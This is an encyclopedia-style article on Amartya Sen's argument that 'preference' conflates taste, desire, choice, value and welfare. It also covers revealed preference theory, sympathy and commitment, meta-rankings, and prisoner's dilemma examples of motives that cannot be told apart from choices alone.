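# Sen on the ambiguity of preference: tastes, desires, choices, values and what can be inferred about what people want

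## What is a preference, and how do economists read it from choices?

A preference is a comparison between options, such as tea over coffee, a flat in town over a house in the country, or one tax law over another. Economists use preferences to predict what people will do, and many also use them to judge whether a policy leaves people better off. Philosophers use the word in theories of rational action and of the good life. Since the 1970s Amartya Sen, who works in both fields, has argued that the word covers several different things, and that choices alone cannot show which one is involved.

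Economists have a precise way of writing down what a person prefers, but it leaves out the person's reasons. For example, a woman who votes for an income tax cut in a referendum may like restaurant meals and expect to eat more of them, which is a matter of taste. She may badly want the finance minister to lose, a desire that motivates her to vote. She may have worked out that the cut is worth 600 euros a year to her. Or she may believe that the state has no right to so large a share of anyone's earnings, in which case she would vote the same way even if the cut cost her money. Several of these reasons may apply at once.

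### Rankings and the numbers that stand for them

A preference relation is a ranking of options that leaves out the person's reasons for it. The usual notation is x ≻ y for "she prefers x to y", x ∼ y for "she is indifferent between them", and x ≽ y for "she likes x at least as much as y". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective, because each belongs to a person or group, and comparative, because each relates one item to another. A person can want something, or call it good, without comparing it with anything else.

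Economists normally also assume that preferences are complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options x and y, either x ≽ y or y ≽ x. People can often choose without complete preferences, since someone who knows which of five things she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Transitivity means that if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

The best-known argument for transitivity concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She brings A to a dealer, who offers her C in exchange for A and ten cents, then B for C and ten cents, then A for B and ten cents. She accepts each time. She now has the stamp she started with and thirty cents less, and the dealer can start again. The argument assumes that she will always pay some small sum for a swap she likes, however many she has already paid for.

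A utility function represents a ranking by giving each option x a number u(x), so that u(x) ≥ u(y) exactly when x ≽ y. Suppose the voter ranks three uses of public money: a tax cut first, school spending second, paying off debt third. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 1,000, 7 and −4, because only the order of the numbers matters, not the size of the gaps between them.

Nineteenth-century economists such as William Stanley Jevons and Francis Edgeworth used utility to mean an amount of pleasure, so a gap of five units was a real difference in feeling. Hands (2007), in *Economics, Psychology, and the History of Consumer Choice Theory*, describes how this view lost support once scientists stopped accepting introspection as a form of observation. Vilfredo Pareto, and in 1934 John Hicks and Roy Allen, kept only the ranking of options. This did not weaken the theory of demand,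 because any set of utility numbers that preserves the ranking predicts the same purchases.

### Samuelson's fresh start

Paul Samuelson, a doctoral student at Harvard in the late 1930s, thought that this reform had stopped halfway. *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics*, his Nobel lecture (Samuelson, 1970), described the circular reasoning in utility theory. Austrian economists insisted that people maximise their utility. When asked what utility was, they answered that people would not have acted as they did unless it maximised their satisfaction. Samuelson wrote that, with utility removed, this argument reduces to "people do what they do".

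The newer theory had a similar weakness. It used indifference curves, which join the combinations of goods that a person ranks as equal. In a 1938 paper, *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour*, Samuelson pointed out that if nobody can know utility by introspection, many will doubt that anybody can know the slope of an indifference curve that way either. He proposed to start instead from things an observer can see, namely prices, the shopper's budget and the goods she buys. He would assume that her purchases meet one condition of consistency and derive the theory of demand from that, without any psychology. The ranking that an economist attributes to a person solely from her choices was later called revealed preference.

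He thought of the test as a student, while arguing with one of his teachers. He saw that two shopping trips could be enough to refute the claim that a person is maximising anything.

Here is an invented example of two inconsistent choices. In the first week, apples cost 1 euro and loaves 2 euros, and a shopper spends 10 euros on 2 apples and 4 loaves. She could have bought 4 apples and 2 loaves for 8 euros. In the second week, apples cost 2 euros and loaves 1 euro, and she spends 10 euros on 4 apples and 2 loaves. Her first basket would now have cost 8 euros. Each week she turns down a basket she could afford and buys in the other week, so no fixed ranking of baskets can explain both purchases if she always buys the best one she can afford. More generally, let p¹ and p² be the prices in the two weeks, and q¹ and q² the baskets she buys, where the baskets differ. If p¹·q² ≤ p¹·q¹, she could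 have afforded the second basket in the first week. Consistency then requires p²·q¹ > p²·q², which means that she could not have afforded the first basket in the second week.

### The weak axiom on a menu of three

This reasoning doesn't depend on prices. A menu is the set of options from which a person chooses, such as a budget, a ballot or a restaurant menu. A choice function records what she picks from each menu. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, write it as c(A), the one element she picks from the menu A.

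The weak axiom of revealed preference is then short. If a person picks x from a menu that also offers y, she never picks y from a menu that also offers x. In symbols, where x and y are different options and both belong to menus A and B:

if c(A) = x, then c(B) ≠ y.

The three uses of public money can be combined into four menus with more than one option. Here are two possible records of a voter's choices from these menus.

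| Menu | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| tax cut, schools, debt | tax cut | tax cut |
| tax cut, schools | tax cut | schools |
| tax cut, debt | tax cut | tax cut |
| schools, debt | schools | schools |

The first record passes because it fits the ranking tax cut ≻ schools ≻ debt. She picks the tax cut whenever it is available and schools when it is not. The second record fails in its first two rows. She picks the tax cut over schools when all three options are available, but schools over the tax cut when debt repayment is removed. No single ranking of the three options can produce these choices, though people can have good reasons for making them.

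Rubinstein and Salant note that when someone breaks the axiom, the order in which she makes her decisions affects what she chooses. The second voter picks the tax cut when all three options are on one ballot, but she picks schools if she is first asked whether she wants to pay off debt, declines, and then chooses between the other two.

### What consistency buys

Suppose a person's record of choices covers every menu that can be formed from a finite list of options, and never breaks the axiom. An economist can then build a ranking from it by placing x above y when the person picks x from the menu {x, y}. The ranking is complete because the record includes a choice from every pair.

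To show that her ranking is transitive, suppose she picks x over y and y over z. She cannot pick z from {x, y, z}, because she picked y when z was available, and she cannot pick y, because she picked x when y was available. So she picks x, and by the axiom she must also pick x from {x, z}. The same reasoning shows that she always picks the highest-ranked option from a larger menu. Numbering the options from the bottom of the ranking upwards gives a utility function that her choices maximise. Conversely, someone who always picks the highest available option in a fixed ranking will never break the axiom.

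Shopping is a harder case, because a shopper faces only budgets and never a choice between just two baskets. Three baskets can then form a circle, the first revealed preferred to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first, without any two purchases contradicting each other. Samuelson suspected that ruling out such circles would complete the theory, but he could not prove it and left the conjecture out of his paper. Hendrik Houthakker proved it in 1950, and economists call the condition that rules out circles the strong axiom. As Isaac recounts in his course notes, David Gale later constructed a pattern of demand that satisfies the weak axiom but breaks the strong one, so the weak axiom is not enough for budgets. Kenneth Arrow had meanwhile extended the weak axiom to menus of every kind, where it is sufficient. Sen showed in 1971 that it need only cover all the menus of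 two and three options.

Saying that a person maximises utility here means only that their choices fit a utility function. The economist constructs that function from the choices and learns nothing more from it about what the person was thinking. Samuelson compared this with physics, where a falling apple follows the path that minimises a certain integral without deliberating.

The economist gains a compact description, and sometimes a surprising prediction. Samuelson illustrated this with a firm that buys ninety-nine inputs. Describing its behaviour directly would require ninety-nine demand functions, each depending on ninety-nine prices. If the firm maximises profit, an economist can derive them all from a single revenue function. It also follows that if a higher price for fertiliser makes the firm buy more caviar, a higher price for caviar will make it buy more fertiliser. The economist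 can predict this without ever having seen the price of caviar change.

Some economists start from preferences and treat choices as their result, while others start from choices and treat the preference ranking as a formal description of them. Osmani, in *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen*, identifies the second approach with revealed preference theory. Most economists never went as far as the young Samuelson proposed, and still think of preferences as something in the mind. Samuelson himself may soon have moved away from his early proposal. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, argues that he favoured the ordinal utility approach from about the middle of 1938, and that his reputation for wanting to rid economics of utility is misleading.

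From the start, Samuelson separated his theory of choice from welfare economics, which judges whether people are better or worse off. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, quotes his warning that nothing in the 1938 paper "touches upon at any point the problem of welfare economics", except by exposing how the traditional theory had confused the two subjects. Samuelson's theory was about what a shopper will buy when, for example, the price of bread doubles. Concluding that what she buys is good for her requires a further premise about people and their choices, which the weak axiom does not supply.

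### Other things that go by the name of preference

Economists can also ask people what they prefer. A stated preference is the ranking a person reports, for example when a pollster asks the voter to rank the three uses of public money. This ranking can include options she will never have. Rubinstein and Salant give the example of what a person would do as emperor of Rome.

Stated and revealed preferences are both rankings, one inferred from what people say and the other from what they choose. Taste, desire, choice, value and welfare are different kinds of things.

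A taste is a liking that concerns a person's own consumption or experience. Someone who likes summer better than winter has that taste all year, even though she never gets to choose the season.

A desire is a mental state that moves a person towards something, whether or not she endorses the desire or acts on it. A man who has given up smoking may still want a cigarette, wish that he didn't, and not smoke one. Sugden (1991), in *Rational Choice*, separates desires from beliefs by a test that goes back to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A belief is supposed to fit the world, and a person should give it up if it doesn't, whereas she satisfies a desire by making the world fit it.

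A choice is what somebody picks from a menu. A guest who takes the nearest glass from a tray without looking has made a choice, even if he had no view about the drinks.

A value is a standard that a person accepts for judging what is good or right, including for others. A landlord may believe the law should protect tenants from sudden eviction, even though she knows it would cost her money.

A person's welfare is how well their own life goes. A family being slowly poisoned by lead from their water pipes is worse off, even though no one in the family knows about the lead or has ever chosen or wanted anything because of it.

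## What did Sen find ambiguous about preference?

Economists often conflate choice and welfare because they use the word "preference" for both. Sen (1973), in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, distinguished the two uses. In the first, a person's preference is whatever ranking accounts for her choices, so saying that she prefers x to y means only that she picks x when she could have had y. In the second, her preference is what she thinks is better for her. Both uses are common in everyday English. Someone who says he prefers the aisle seat may mean that he always books it, or that he is more comfortable there.

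The trouble starts when an argument changes from one use to the other halfway through. Take the landlord who believes the law should protect tenants from sudden eviction, and suppose she votes for such a law knowing that it will cost her money. An economist might reason like this:

1. She chose the law, so she prefers it.
2. What a person prefers is what she thinks is better for her.
3. So she thinks the law is better for her.

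Step 1 uses "prefers" in the choice sense, and step 2 uses it in the welfare sense. Either step could be accepted as a definition, but step 3 is a factual claim about what the landlord believes, and it is false. The economist reached it without asking her anything. Sen wrote in 1977 that he had no strong views on which use of the word was correct. He only wanted economists to stop using both at once to derive a fact about people from two definitions.

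A strict follower of the young Samuelson, who kept welfare out of his theory of choice, might reply that he never takes step 2. Ian Little wrote in 1949, in a passage that Martins quotes from Sen, that consistent behaviour can be explained "without reference to anything other than behavior". But Sen thought that the word "revealed" implied something beyond behaviour. The book chapter *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality* explains his argument that a person can reveal a preference only if there is some state of mind for her behaviour to reveal. Even then, her behaviour may not reveal it, for example because she is trying to hide what she wants.

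"Interpretational ambiguity" describes Sen's point but is not a quotation from him. In *Individual Preference as the Basis of Social Choice*, Sen (1997) counted "interpretational versatility" among the strengths of social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine many people's rankings into one decision. A theorem about rankings holds whether they represent people's interests or their moral judgements. But anyone who applies the theorem to a real decision has to say which the rankings represent, and Sen thought the field tended to neglect such questions of substance.

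### How every consistent chooser comes out selfish

*Rational Fools* (Sen, 1977) examines the claim that people act only from self-interest. Edgeworth called this the first principle of economics in 1881, though he thought the typical person of his century was "an impure egoist, a mixed utilitarian". This raises the question of why he would build a theory on a principle he believed to be false.

Edgeworth assumed self-interest partly because he was joining an old debate about whether selfish behaviour could serve the general good. Answering that question requires a model of selfish people, whatever real people are like. He also thought self-interest was a fair assumption for war and trade, because it seemed absurd that people would act for the good of everyone there. Sen replied that people also act for the sake of groups that lie between oneself and everyone, including families, friends,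 neighbourhoods and social classes.

Economists can conclude that people are selfish without any evidence, by defining personal utility in terms of choice. If you choose x and reject y, an economist says you have revealed a preference for x and assigns x a higher personal utility than y. By this definition, you maximise your own utility in everything you do, unless you are inconsistent. Sen wrote that this is true whether you care only about yourself or are "a raving altruist or a class conscious militant".

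If a miner strikes for ten weeks without pay and would do so again, his choices fit a ranking with striking above working, so a utility function can represent them. But it is a mistake to call that function "his own utility" and then infer from the name that the strike was good for him, or that he struck because he expected it to be. Sen noted that Joseph Butler had already argued against this way of defining self-interest in sermons of 1726.

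Sen thought that observation could in principle refute the theory, since people could break its consistency conditions. In practice, it is hard to test on everyday behaviour. A man who eats fish on Monday and lamb on Tuesday may simply like variety, and if a year passes between two purchases, his tastes may have changed. Sen guessed that a poll of economists would find some who thought the theory unfalsifiable, some who thought it falsifiable but so far unrefuted, and some who thought it plainly false.

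Even perfectly consistent choices wouldn't show whether a person is selfish. Consumer theory can make shoppers seem selfish, because it relates a shopper's utility only to the goods in her own basket. But she chooses only what goes in her own basket or her family's, so her purchases don't show that she is indifferent to what other people eat.

### Too little and too much

Sen thought that behind all this was the idea that the only way to understand what someone really prefers is to look at their choices. He joked that economists were not alone in thinking this way, since an English literature examination at Calcutta University had once asked him to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and then say which of them he would choose.

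Sen objected that revealed preference assumes both too little and too much. It assumes too little because choice is not the only evidence about preferences and welfare. A researcher can ask the landlord why she voted as she did, and the landlord can reflect on her own reasons.

Inferring a person's welfare from their choices assumes too much because a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare may be only one. Suppose a man turns down a better-paid job to stay in his home town. He would enjoy the money, but his sick father lives nearby, and years ago he promised his brother not to leave him to cope alone. His decision doesn't show how much each of these considerations weighed. An economist who takes it as a measure of the man's own welfare has in effect given the promise a weight of zero. This objection is the more damaging of the two, since an economist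 can add interviews to a record of choices and still misread the choices.

Sen thought utility theory had too little structure, although people often criticise it for having too much, as if human beings were simpler than the theory. It gives each person a single preference ordering, and economists expect that ordering to reflect his interests, represent his welfare, sum up his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually does. A person who had no use for these distinctions could be perfectly consistent and still be a bit of a fool. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012), an essay on the article, quotes him as saying that economists were preoccupied with a "rational fool decked in the glory of his one all-purpose preference ordering".

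The landlord example shows why one ordering can't serve all four purposes. She is better off financially under the old law, but she thinks the new one should be chosen and votes for it. Her choices don't violate the weak axiom, because she would vote the same way every time.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen distinguished two kinds of concern for others, sympathy and commitment, to separate choice from welfare. Your concern is sympathy if knowing about the torture of other people makes you sick. It is commitment if that knowledge does not make you feel worse off, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. Sympathy in this sense links one person's welfare to another's, and the link can be negative, as when a man suffers at the news of a rival's success.

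Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment differs from the everyday contrast between selfish and kind behaviour, because he described action from sympathy as egoistic in an important sense. A sympathetic person is pleased by others' pleasure and pained by their pain, so helping them can also help her. Economists can model this fairly easily by letting her welfare depend on her friend's welfare as well as on her own goods. Some standard results about markets then fail, but the basic structure of the models survives. Commitment is harder to model because it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare", as *Amartya Sen's commitments* quotes him.

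Sen first gave a narrow definition of commitment. A person acts from commitment when she chooses an act that she believes will give her less welfare than another act open to her. What she believes matters here, because someone who loses her savings in a bad investment has made a mistake, not a sacrifice. When outcomes are uncertain, the comparison is between expected levels of welfare, meaning the welfare of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and then added up. If W is her welfare and E its expected value, she picks an act a although some available act b has

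E[W(b)] > E[W(a)].

The narrow definition of commitment misses people whose duty and advantage coincide. A shopkeeper may give correct change because he thinks cheating is wrong, while his honesty also brings customers back. Sen therefore added a broader definition, under which the shopkeeper's choice still counts as commitment if he would be honest in at least one situation where honesty was no longer best for him, such as giving change to a tourist who will never return. Sen admitted that this can be hard to establish, even about oneself, because people do not always know what they would have done in other circumstances. Remorse makes it harder, because a woman who would have been miserable after breaking a promise acted from commitment only if she kept it out of duty and not just to avoid the misery.

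Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, concludes from a close reading of Sen's article that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in the effect she expects on her welfare. Someone who acts from commitment may expect to end up better off, worse off or the same. Peacock also finds that the narrow definition of commitment covers some sympathetic acts. Suppose a woman visits a lonely neighbour because the visit will cheer her up too, although she believes a concert would cheer her up more. She acts from sympathy because her aim is her own welfare, but her act also meets the narrow definition of commitment because she expects less welfare from it than from the concert. The overlap disappears if commitment requires a reason unrelated to the person's own welfare.

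Sympathy need not lead to action. A man who hears that a friend has recovered from an illness may be happier, though there is nothing for him to do. Peacock argues that this is the basic kind of sympathy in Sen's article, and that action from sympathy builds on it.

Sen's other illustration is a story about two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. Boy A tells boy B to choose, and B immediately takes the large one. A is upset and says this was very unfair. B asks which one A would have taken if he had chosen first. A says he would, of course, have taken the small one. B replies that he doesn't see why A is complaining, since A got the small one.

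B has a point if A would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, because he enjoys B's pleasure in the large one. B's choice then gives A the same apple and the same pleasure. Sen infers from A's anger that sympathy was probably not the motive. A may have thought that whoever chooses first ought to leave the better apple for the other.

However, the story is weaker evidence than it looks. A may be lying about what he would have done. Or he may have wanted the pleasure of being generous, which B took away from him, in which case his motive was his own satisfaction. In a book on Sen's idea of commitment, Peacock finds much unclear in the example. He reports that Geoffrey Brennan doubted whether it shows commitment at all, and he offers a reading in which A is following a norm.

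### Where commitment might matter

Sen accepted that commitment plays little part in most private shopping, with occasional exceptions such as boycotts of South African avocados. He expected it to matter more for public goods, such as roads and parks, which many people can use at once. If a city charges each resident according to how much she says a new park is worth to her, a selfish resident will understate it, and the city may not build a park that people would have been glad to pay for. Economists had designed payment schemes to make it in residents' interest to tell the truth.

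Sen doubted that people always give whatever answer best serves their own interests. He imagined a stranger asking a local man the way to the railway station. The local man points to the post office instead and asks him to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the envelope and check for anything valuable. A society in which everyone behaved like this would hardly function.

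Large elections are another case. One vote almost never decides the result, and voting takes time, so on a selfish calculation most people have little reason to vote. Many vote anyway. Sen suggested that they may simply want to record their true preference. That would be commitment only if the wish comes from something like a sense of duty. Turnout figures can't show whether it does, because people may also vote because they enjoy it or fear what the neighbours will think if they don't.

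Employers rely on commitment too, since nobody can design a system of supervision and bonuses that gives every worker a selfish reason to make every effort. The loyalty involved may be limited, as when workers in a wage dispute feel strong solidarity with one another and none with the rest of the country. Sen left open how common commitment is, and expected it to vary from one field to another. He thought that finding out would take introspection and discussion as well as watching what people choose.

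### Ranking one's own rankings

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi had proposed that each person has two preference orderings. Her ethical preferences are those she would have on impersonal grounds alone, and her subjective preferences are the ones she actually has, based on her own interests or on anything else. Sen thought two orderings were better than one but still too few. Someone may act against her own welfare for the sake of her neighbourhood, which is neither self-interest nor impartial concern for everybody. Rankings can also be moral to different degrees, with one more moral than a second but less moral than a third.

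Sen proposed ranking preference rankings at a conference in Bristol in 1972. Let X be a set of alternatives, and let Y be the set of possible rankings of X. A meta-ranking is a ranking of Y. With three alternatives and no ties, Y contains six rankings.

Here is an invented example. A woman has 200 euros, and can buy herself a coat, buy a gift for her sister or give the money to flood relief abroad. Three of the rankings that describe her are these:

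| Ranking | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests apart from sympathy | coat | gift | flood relief |
| Her welfare, including sympathy | gift | coat | flood relief |
| Her actual choices | gift | flood relief | coat |

She would like the coat, but her sister's delight would please her even more, so the gift ranks first for her welfare. If the gift is not available, she gives to flood relief even though she believes the coat would make her happier, which is commitment in the narrow sense. She thinks that morally flood relief should come first, then the gift, then the coat, but she doesn't live up to this ideal. Her moral meta-ranking puts the ideal ranking first, followed by her actual choices, then her welfare, which includes her love for her sister, and finally her interests apart from sympathy. If she could state only the ideal ranking, she could not say that some failures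 are worse than others.

A meta-ranking can leave out some possible rankings, and it can represent a political programme or a wish for different tastes as well as a moral view. Sen mentions someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more, and an addict who is better off with heroin given his present tastes but would prefer not to have those tastes. *Amartya Sen's commitments* adds that such a wish can change what people do. A man who likes lamb better may order the vegetarian dish because he would rather be someone who eats that way.

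The same essay points out that there is no good theory of how principles, identity, solidarity, fairness and self-interest combine into a decision. Meta-rankings let a person describe the conflict between his taste for lamb and his principles, but they can't be used to predict what he will order. Sen himself said that they provide a structure, not a theory. He thought they could help explain why people cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish, but both do worse if both are selfish than if both cooperate.

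This richer structure also needs more information. Observation of the woman's choices could reveal at most the last row of the table, and she would have to supply the others by talking or thinking about them. Sen gave a technical illustration of how much talk could add. Suppose she says that for her welfare the gift comes first, then the coat, then flood relief. A researcher then asks which of two altered rankings is closer to this one:

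- coat, gift, flood relief
- gift, flood relief, coat

One swaps the top two items and the other swaps the bottom two. If she answers that the ranking with the coat first is closer, then swapping the gift and the coat distorts her welfare less than swapping the coat and flood relief. Where W is her welfare,

W(gift) − W(coat) < W(coat) − W(flood relief).

A ranking of rankings compares the sizes of two gaps, which an ordinary ranking never does. Sen compared the method to a police officer showing a witness pictures and asking which face is more like the suspect's. A researcher who went on to rankings of rankings of rankings could measure the gaps as precisely as she liked, provided the answers met certain consistency conditions. Sen offered this as an example of what economists can do once they stop treating choices as the only evidence, and did not claim that it was the best way to learn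 about someone's welfare.

### Agency and well-being

Sen later took a different approach to the gap between choice and welfare in *Well-being, Agency and Freedom*, lectures published in 1985. He distinguished a person's well-being from her agency, which is her pursuit of the goals and values she has reason to hold, whether or not they do her any good. A doctor who leaves a comfortable practice to work in a war zone may achieve more of what she cares about while her own life gets worse.

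Sen made a related point about motives in *The Standard of Living*, a pair of lectures he gave at Cambridge in the same year. People do things for national pride, for the glory of their football team or for the benefit of a great-aunt, and the effect on their own well-being may be a side issue. He considered the reply that failure would make them unhappy. Someone who campaigns for twenty years for her country's independence will be miserable if the campaign fails, so her well-being does depend on it. But she did not campaign to avoid being miserable, and the strength of her desire for independence is a poor measure of how much better her own life would go if her country gained it.

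According to Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Sen went further in another work of 1985, claiming that commitment breaks the link between a person's choices and her own goals, as well as the link between her choices and her welfare. The campaigner still pursues a goal of her own, even if it isn't her own good, but a trade unionist who joins a strike he voted against may be acting on the union's goal instead of his. The claim about goals is much stronger than the one about welfare, and Philip Pettit objects to it. Daniel Hausman counts commitments among the things that shape a person's preferences, and Elizabeth Anderson connects them with acting as part of a group.

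### Pleasure, desire and choice

The word "utility" is ambiguous, like "preference". Sen found that economists gave it three meanings: pleasure, the fulfilment of desire and choice. He also found that they used it in two ways. Some treat utility as the thing that makes a life go well, while others use it to value other things, such as the goods a person owns. That makes six combinations, and economists had moved between them without always noticing.

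The answer can depend on which use is meant, even when a person's tastes stay the same. Suppose someone has a small basket of goods in the first year and a large one in the second. These invented numbers show how much pleasure each basket would give her in each year.

| | Small basket | Large basket |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 8 | 10 |
| Second year | 4 | 6 |

In both years she ranks the large basket above the small one. If utility measures the goods by her ranking, she is better off in the second year, when she has the large basket. If utility is pleasure, she is better off in the first year, when her pleasure is 8 rather than 6. The economist Arthur Pigou had written about welfare in both ways.

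Sen accepted that happiness is one of the things that make a life go well, but denied that it is the only one. He also did not think it could be used to measure how well a life goes, because being pleased is not a way of judging anything. For example, a man can still value a career in music after he has learnt to be happy without it.

Desire is closer to judgement, but it is not the same. People can want things they don't value, as when an ex-smoker wants a cigarette. It also makes sense to say you desire friendship because you value it, but it would be strange to say you value it because you desire it. Sen thought desires were still useful evidence of what people value, but that their strength was a poor basis for comparing one person's welfare with another's, partly because people with little hope may learn to want little.

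Sen was most critical of defining utility as choice, which he said confuses choosing with benefiting. He attributed the definition's popularity to an obsession with observability and the odd belief that choices are the only thing about people that can be observed. The definition also gives no way to compare two people's utility, since each person makes only her own choices. Harsanyi and others had tried to solve this by asking people whether they would rather be one person or another, but Sen thought the answers to these imaginary choices were hard to interpret. Even a single person's choices depend on her motives. Someone who spends a Saturday repairing her great-aunt's roof could make the same choice for her aunt's sake, because she enjoys the work, or because she promised.

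## Why can different motives lead to the same choice?

A prisoner's dilemma with numerical payoffs shows how several motives can produce the same choice. The police hold two suspects, Rosa and Karl, in separate cells. Each can stay silent or confess, and neither knows what the other will do. These invented payoffs count only each prisoner's own sentence, and a higher number means a lighter sentence.

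| | Karl stays silent | Karl confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Rosa stays silent | Rosa 3, Karl 3 | Rosa 0, Karl 4 |
| Rosa confesses | Rosa 4, Karl 0 | Rosa 1, Karl 1 |

If Karl stays silent, Rosa gets 4 by confessing and 3 by staying silent. If Karl confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. Confessing is better for her by one point either way, and the same is true for Karl. But if both confess, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both staying silent.

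### Four reasons for Rosa's silence

Suppose Rosa stays silent. She may care about Karl and value each outcome at her own payoff plus w times his. If Karl is silent, her silence is worth 3 + 3w to her and confessing is worth 4. If Karl confesses, her silence is worth 4w and confessing is worth 1 + w. In both cases, silence is better when w > 1/3. So if she cares about his sentence more than a third as much as her own, she stays silent whatever she expects him to do.

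Or she may want to return loyalty for loyalty. Suppose mutual silence is worth an extra 2 to her, for a total of 5. If she expects Karl to stay silent, she gets 5 from silence and 4 from confessing, so she stays silent too. If she expects him to confess, she gets 0 from silence and 1 from confessing, so she confesses.

She may also be afraid of Karl's friends, who punish anyone who talks to the police. Their revenge would reduce her payoff by 2. Confessing then brings her 2 if Karl is silent and −1 if he confesses, while silence brings her 3 or 0 respectively.

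Finally, she may follow a rule against informing on people. Her ranking of the outcomes hasn't changed, and being the only one who confesses is still at the top, but she doesn't act on that ranking. Sen calls this commitment, while her concern for Karl could be sympathy.

The table below shows each outcome's value to Rosa under these motives, with w = 1/2 for concern. The rule-follower's values are in the first column of numbers.

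| Outcome | Own sentence only | Concern | Reciprocity | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both silent | 3 | 4.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Only Rosa confesses | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Only Karl confesses | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Both confess | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −1 |

Rosa's motive is underdetermined, meaning that two or more motives fit all the available observations equally well. Concern and fear would lead her to rank the four outcomes in the same order, so even an observer who knew her complete ranking couldn't tell whether she loved Karl or was afraid of his friends. If the harm to her from the revenge were 1.6 instead of 2, the relative sizes of the gaps between the outcomes would match too.

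### Acting as if one wanted something else

In his 1973 article, Sen used the prisoner's dilemma to argue that people may act as if they had preferences other than their real ones. Suppose Rosa and Karl both care only about their own sentences. If each acts on that ranking, each gets a payoff of 1. If each acts as a loyal person would and trusts the other to do the same, each gets a payoff of 3. Both therefore do better, by their own selfish ranking, when they act as if they were loyal.

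An observer who relies on revealed preference sees that Rosa could have confessed and chose not to, so he concludes that she ranks mutual silence above being the only one to confess. Her real ranking is the other way round. The mistake matters if he goes on to judge her welfare, because he will think she is better off with 3 than with 4.

Sen (1974), in *Choice, Ordering and Morality*, connected the game with his proposal for ranking rankings. A moral code could put first the ranking of someone who stays silent whatever her partner does, then the loyal person's ranking, and last the selfish one. People who accept the code may then act on a ranking that isn't their own. In *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on Sen, Peacock sees a striking similarity between this idea and Sen's later claim that commitment can break the link between a person's choices and her own goals. Peacock adds that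 Sen refused to attribute any underlying goal to such a person, even that of obeying a social norm. On this view, Rosa's rule isn't one of the things she wants.

Some game theorists think the example is confused. Ken Binmore holds that the payoffs in a game should already include everything that motivates the players, including sympathy and commitment. In his account, confessing has the higher payoff because we are told that the player would choose it. If Rosa stays silent, then she was never in a prisoner's dilemma. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, accepts part of this. He agrees that if a player cooperates, the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma can't have fully described her motives and constraints.

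But Lehtinen denies that anyone could infer the payoffs from the players' choices in the game. Rosa chooses between silence and confession, and the outcome also depends on Karl's choice. She never chooses between both of them staying silent and both confessing, for example, so her choice can't show how she ranks those two outcomes. Binmore asks what a player would do if she knew the other's decision in advance. Lehtinen replies that this is a different situation from the one the player faces in the game.

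Binmore's convention is reasonable for game theorists because it stops them from adding a new motive halfway through an analysis. But it only changes what we call Rosa's situation. We still have to find out why she was silent before we can write down the right payoffs or predict what she will do when the situation changes.

### What would tell the motives apart

A detective who wants Rosa to confess would benefit from knowing her motive for staying silent. Promising that nobody will ever find out will persuade her if she was only afraid of revenge, but not if she was protecting Karl. He could also show her proof that Karl has already confessed, or arrange things so that her confession no longer affects Karl's sentence. Karl would then get 3 if he stays silent and 4 if he confesses, whatever Rosa does.

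| Change in the situation | Concern | Reciprocity | Fear | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa knows that Karl has confessed | silent | confesses | silent | silent |
| Nobody will find out what she did | silent | silent | confesses | silent |
| Her confession no longer affects Karl | confesses | silent | silent | silent |

In the second and third rows, the loyal Rosa still expects Karl to be silent. Karl's confession leads only a person motivated by reciprocity to confess, secrecy only a person motivated by fear, and the changed payoffs only a person motivated by concern. A person who follows the rule stays silent in all three cases, so these three observations are enough to separate any two of the motives.

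The rule is harder to establish, because the only sign of it in this table is that Rosa never confesses, and people with other motives would never confess either. If she both cares about Karl and fears his friends, she stays silent out of concern when the detective offers secrecy, and out of fear when her confession can't hurt Karl. To test this, the detective would have to offer her secrecy and a confession that can't hurt Karl at the same time. Or she may dislike informing so much that she loses 2 points by doing it, whoever knows about it and whoever it hurts. This is an ordinary preference, and it fits all three rows.

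The detective could test for this by raising the reward. If the only prisoner to confess gets 10 instead of 4, a woman whose dislike of informing lowers her payoff by 2 will confess, since 8 is more than 3. But if her dislike lowers it by 20, she will stay silent, as would someone with a strict rule. Rules can also have exceptions. "Never inform on someone who hasn't informed on you" leads to the same choices as reciprocity in every row of the table, and a rule with an exception for very large rewards is hard to tell from a moderate dislike.

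This difficulty is partly practical, since an observer can look for another situation in which the two motives lead to different choices, but sometimes no such situation exists. If Rosa's rule never leads her to break the weak axiom, an economist can always write down a preference that would have led her to make the same choices, and none of her later choices will prove him wrong.

### When beliefs and desires trade places

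Reciprocity brings in a further problem, because a loyal person's choice depends on what she expects. Let q be the probability that Rosa gives to Karl staying silent, and let b be the extra value that mutual silence has for her. Silence is then worth (3 + b)q to her on average. Confessing is worth 4q + (1 − q), or 3q + 1. So she stays silent when

bq > 1.

With b = 2, Rosa stays silent only if she thinks Karl is more likely than not to do the same. If she puts the chance at 40%, she confesses, and an observer can't distinguish her from someone who never cared about loyalty. One Rosa who stays silent may have b = 2 and q = 0.6, and another may have b = 4 and q = 0.3. The second cares more about loyalty and trusts Karl less, but the product of b and q is 1.2 for both.

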